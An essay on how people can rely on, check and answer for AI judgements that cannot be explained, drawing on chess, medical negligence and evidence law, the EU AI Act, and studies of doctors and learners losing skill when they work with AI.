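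Four players are a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved about 6% of the time. All four studied the concepts, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the task. A fairer test would give other grandmasters the same amount of time with AlphaZero games chosen at random.

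Still, the study is a plausible case of a machine's unspoken knowledge passing to people. Nobody had to put the concepts into words, because the grandmasters learned them from examples, much as the Glasgow physicists learned how much grease to put on a thread. But the grandmasters also had decades of training, and a beginner looking at the same positions would probably have learned very little.

In chess, the researchers could check that the players had learned something worth knowing. Agreement with AlphaZero is a good standard only because AlphaZero wins, which anyone can confirm by counting games, since the rules leave no doubt about who won. A grandmaster who doubts a move can play out the alternatives from the same position as often as he likes. The researchers could also produce any number of new positions to test whether a player had grasped a concept or had just memorised the examples.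 A model that chooses research projects might contain equally valuable concepts, but a scientist who learned to agree with it would not know whether her judgement had improved, because she could not go back to the same starting point and try the project that the model had rejected.

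## Who answers for a judgement that cannot be explained

People have long depended on experts who could not fully explain their judgements and whose mistakes might not show for years. They have managed this mainly by controlling who may do the work and what happens to those who do it badly. A surgeon does not have to write down how she knows where to cut, but she must pass examinations and operate for years under supervision to get a licence. Her hospital can compare her complication rates with her colleagues', other surgeons review her difficult cases, and a patient can sue her for careless work.

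English courts still judge medical negligence largely by a test from 1957. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy that the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought them too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. Under this test the jury does not have to decide which doctors were right, but a whole profession can share a mistake. In 1997 the House of Lords added that a court may reject an accepted practice that does not withstand logical analysis.

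### An expert who relies on experience

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999) arose after a minivan's tyre blew out and the vehicle overturned, killing one passenger and injuring the others. The survivors relied on a tyre analyst, Dennis Carlson, who blamed a defect. His method was to look for four signs that the owner had driven on an underinflated or overloaded tyre, such as extra wear at the edges of the tread. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre showed traces of all four and had two badly repaired punctures, but he judged by sight and touch that none of this was serious enough to matter.

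In *Daubert* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable scientific evidence from the jury. It suggested they consider whether a theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. In Carlson's case, the Court later extended this duty to technical and other specialised knowledge, but left judges free to decide which of the four factors fit a given expert.

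The U.S. Supreme Court requires an expert who relies on personal experience to bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field bring to their ordinary work. Justice Breyer gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. She may be unable to say how she does it, but a judge can ask whether she prepared in a way that other testers would accept.

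Carlson did not meet this standard. He could not tell whether the tyre had run for 10,000 miles or 50,000, although he claimed to see much subtler things in it. Nobody showed that other tyre experts used his rule of two signs. The Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude his opinion.

The test leaves room for tacit knowledge because an expert can pass it without explaining everything she knows. But it works only if her field has sound standards to judge her by. Breyer noted that general acceptance among astrologers would not show that astrology is reliable.

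### Which safeguards work for a model

A track record is easier to build for a model than for a person. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old X-rays in a day, while a surgeon may need years to perform a thousand operations. The result applies to every copy of that model but may not apply to the next version, so the hospital has to repeat the test after each update. The hospital can only build this record for judgements where it finds out the right answer.

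Doctors could supervise an AI model partly as they supervise a trainee, reviewing every recommendation at first and fewer as its record improves. Senior doctors also question trainees about their reasons, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its recommendation.

Licensing examinations are a poorer guide. They test a small part of what a doctor needs to know, which is usually enough because someone who can answer the questions has also spent years on wards and learned much that the exam doesn't cover. A model can pass without that experience. It may fail on something the examiners never thought to ask, like the models that overlooked the value of a goat after an apocalypse. Peer review by a second model has a similar weakness, since models often make the same mistakes.

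Sanctions do not carry over from people to AI systems. A doctor has a reason to be careful because she knows she could lose her licence and her living. If a regulator withdraws a model, the loss falls on the company that sells it. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that, in a discussion among American judges about faked evidence, Judge Richard Sullivan called the threat of disbarment the greatest safeguard against it. The threat works because a lawyer has to present the evidence, whatever software produced it.

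### Commitment and the responsibility gap

Polanyi thought that answering for a judgement was part of making one, and he compared a sentence that nobody asserts to an unsigned cheque. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described comprehension as "a responsible act claiming universal validity". A radiologist who calls a shadow a tumour cannot derive this from rules, but she is claiming that any competent colleague ought to agree, and she accepts that she may be wrong.

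On his view, no one answers for a model's verdict until a person adopts it. The verdict may be more accurate than her own judgement, and she may have excellent reasons to adopt it, such as the results of a large trial. But she then answers for the decision to rely on it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be nobody who can fairly answer. His argument for what he called the responsibility gap goes roughly like this:

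1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns that it picked up from data and that no programmer wrote.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So neither of them is responsible when it does harm.

Matthias concluded that a society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

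Most replies dispute the first step. A dog's owner cannot foresee whom it might bite, and a hospital cannot foresee which mistake a junior doctor will make, but both know the kind of thing that can go wrong and can take precautions. In the same way, a developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, a hospital decides which patients to use it on, and a doctor decides whether to follow it. Each can answer for that decision without being able to predict the model's next output.

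The law can also make someone pay without finding anybody at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to show that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove the defect, a court may presume it. But the directive covers injury and damage to property, so it would not help a scientist who lost a year to a bad research recommendation.

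These replies deal with compensation better than with blame. When several people each made a small and defensible decision, none of them may deserve much blame for the result. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. People tend to blame the human operators of automated systems for failures the operators could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor with thirty seconds to approve each recommendation could easily end up in this position. The Bolam test might protect her if most doctors approved such recommendations as quickly, but then the patient could hold only the hospital or the developer to account.

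### Accuracy before explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that in medicine it should matter more whether a system has proved accurate than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because they work, without fully knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder.

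London also pointed out that medical explanations are often wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people whose hearts beat irregularly after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a warning of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so the treatment seemed to make sense. But in a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Requiring a convincing explanation would not have protected patients, because doctors already had one.

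A case from the 1990s shows the danger of judging a system only by its accuracy. Researchers trained several systems on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because the hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who used the rule to send them home might have killed them. The researchers abandoned the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned.

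London can reply that accuracy on old records is not the accuracy he asks for, and that a trial in which the system guided treatment would have exposed the mistake. But the trial would have exposed it by harming some of the asthmatic patients, while reading the rule harmed nobody. Even an incomplete explanation is therefore worth having before a trial, as a safe way to find some of the mistakes.

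His argument is strongest where results come quickly and everybody agrees on which results are good, as with surviving pneumonia. Someone who uses a model to choose research projects usually has neither a reliable explanation nor a record of results, so the best she can do is limit how much depends on the model's choice.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have drawn on all these ideas. Some rules require reasons for a decision, some require records of how it came about, and some require evidence that the system gets good results.

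The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. They include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, in the National Law Review's summary, and AI in products such as medical devices. Ranking research proposals is not on the list. The main duties that bear on unexplained judgement are these:

- Logging: the system must automatically record events while it runs, and the organisation using it must normally keep the logs for at least six months.
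- Transparency: the provider must tell that organisation how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output.
- Human oversight: the organisation must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. They must be able to override it or stop it, and the Act warns of their tendency to rely on it too much.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Separate transparency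 duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026).

Article 86 of the Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), also gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so a patient could not invoke it against a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anybody can rely on the article before December 2027.

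An older European law already requires reasons for fully automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit, and she asked how the assessment was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

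The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had earned €200 more a month. It can work this out even for a neural network that nobody understands, by changing the income and running the network again. The answer would be true and useful to her, but she still would not know whether income deserved that much weight.

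American courts have no special rule for AI evidence. An expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show that it is reliable, under the rule the Supreme Court interpreted in *Kumho Tire*. But a police officer might report a face recognition program's output without knowing how the program works. A committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by holding such output to the standard for experts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the committee's revised draft, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

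According to the draft's commentary, a court should usually find that the reliability of a system nobody can explain has not been established. But an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The committee compares this with testimony from experience, where a witness must explain how her experience led to her conclusion. London would approve of accepting good results in place of an explanation.

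The committee decided in May 2026 not to proceed with the rule for now, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was then at least three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium with outside specialists for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

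The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI system told them. The existing exceptions to the hearsay rule would then admit the more trustworthy statements. Furman's committee had considered hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a model. A lawyer can put new questions to a model, but it does not testify under oath and faces no penalty for a false answer.

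| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Records |
| AI Act, transparency to organisations using the system | Postponed to the same dates | Results, with some account of how to interpret them |
| AI Act, human oversight | Postponed to the same dates | A competent person who can intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but perhaps not yet usable | Reasons |
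| EU data protection law, after Dun & Bradstreet | In force | Reasons |
| Draft US Rule 707 | Not adopted | Results, and usually an expert's explanation |

### Whether a competent person can oversee a model

The AI Act's oversight duty assumes that a trained person will notice when a model is wrong. She also has to leave it alone when it is right. For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the two together is:

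accuracy = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c

Here m is the share of cases the model gets right, c is the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that she overturns. She improves the result only if (1 − m)c is larger than mf.

Suppose she catches 40% of the mistakes. If the model is right 80% of the time, she corrects eight cases in every hundred, and she does more good than harm as long as she overturns fewer than 10% of its right answers. If the model is right 98% of the time, she corrects less than one case in a hundred, and she must overturn fewer than 0.8% of its right answers to do more good than harm. A person who was a useful check on an early model may therefore worsen the results of a later, more accurate one, even if her skill has not changed.

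People also find it hard to disagree with a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and no real patient depended on their answers. Still, experience seems to have offered some protection against wrong suggestions, so it matters whether people who work with AI keep their skill.

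### Losing a skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Four Polish centres began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres did not use it for every patient, so Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

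| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and looked less carefully without it.

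The study compared centres before and after they introduced AI, without randomising doctors to work with or without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have hurried. AI usually raises detection rates, but the last row of the table shows a lower rate with AI than the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier. This suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to settle this.

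If AI did cause the drop, the result is also worrying because these doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and this regular practice did not preserve their detection rate.

### Never learning it

A beginner who has AI from the start may not acquire skills in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in a randomised experiment published in 2026. They asked 52 software developers, most early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without help.

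The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would need to check an AI system's work. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The developers' quiz scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Those who had it write the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But the developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The session took little more than an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the experiment does not show what happens over months of work.

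A larger experiment gives better evidence that the design of the tool matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practise mathematics with one of two chatbots or with none. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower in a later examination that everyone took unaided. The second chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Students who used it did even better in practice, but their examination results were about the same as those of students without a chatbot.

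### Where the next checkers will come from

Experts mostly learn to recognise bad work by doing the work for years and seeing what goes wrong. An employer that gives beginners' tasks to a model saves money immediately and is not harmed until it needs a new expert. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs did not show this fall. Other economists have suggested other causes, such as higher interest rates, but the pattern is what one would expect if models were taking over beginners' work.

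The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose 100 people a year become skilled enough to check a certain kind of work, and each works for 30 years, so there are 3,000 checkers at any time. If the number who qualify falls to 40 a year, there will still be 2,400 checkers after ten years, and the total will take thirty years to settle at 1,200. The people who remain will also be the most experienced, so the quality of checking might seem to improve for a while. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the skill of designing nuclear weapons to fade in much the same way.

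This matters less where people can check the result without having the skill. If a proof checker accepts a theorem, people need to understand what the theorem states but not how to find the proof. Few people worry that accountants can no longer add long columns in their heads. A model's advice on an unusual patient or a research project is different, because often only someone who could have made the judgement herself can check it.

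Employers have little reason to solve the problem on their own. A hospital that lets trainees work without AI pays for the slower work and extra supervision, and another hospital can then hire those trainees. Licensing bodies could remove this disadvantage by requiring all trainees to do some work without AI. They already make trainee specialists perform a minimum number of procedures, and could specify that some of these be done without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar problem in 2013, when it found more errors in manual flying and urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Patients may object to being examined without a tool that could find their cancer. A hospital would have to decide how much risk it may ask them to accept so that later patients have a doctor who can tell when the tool is wrong.
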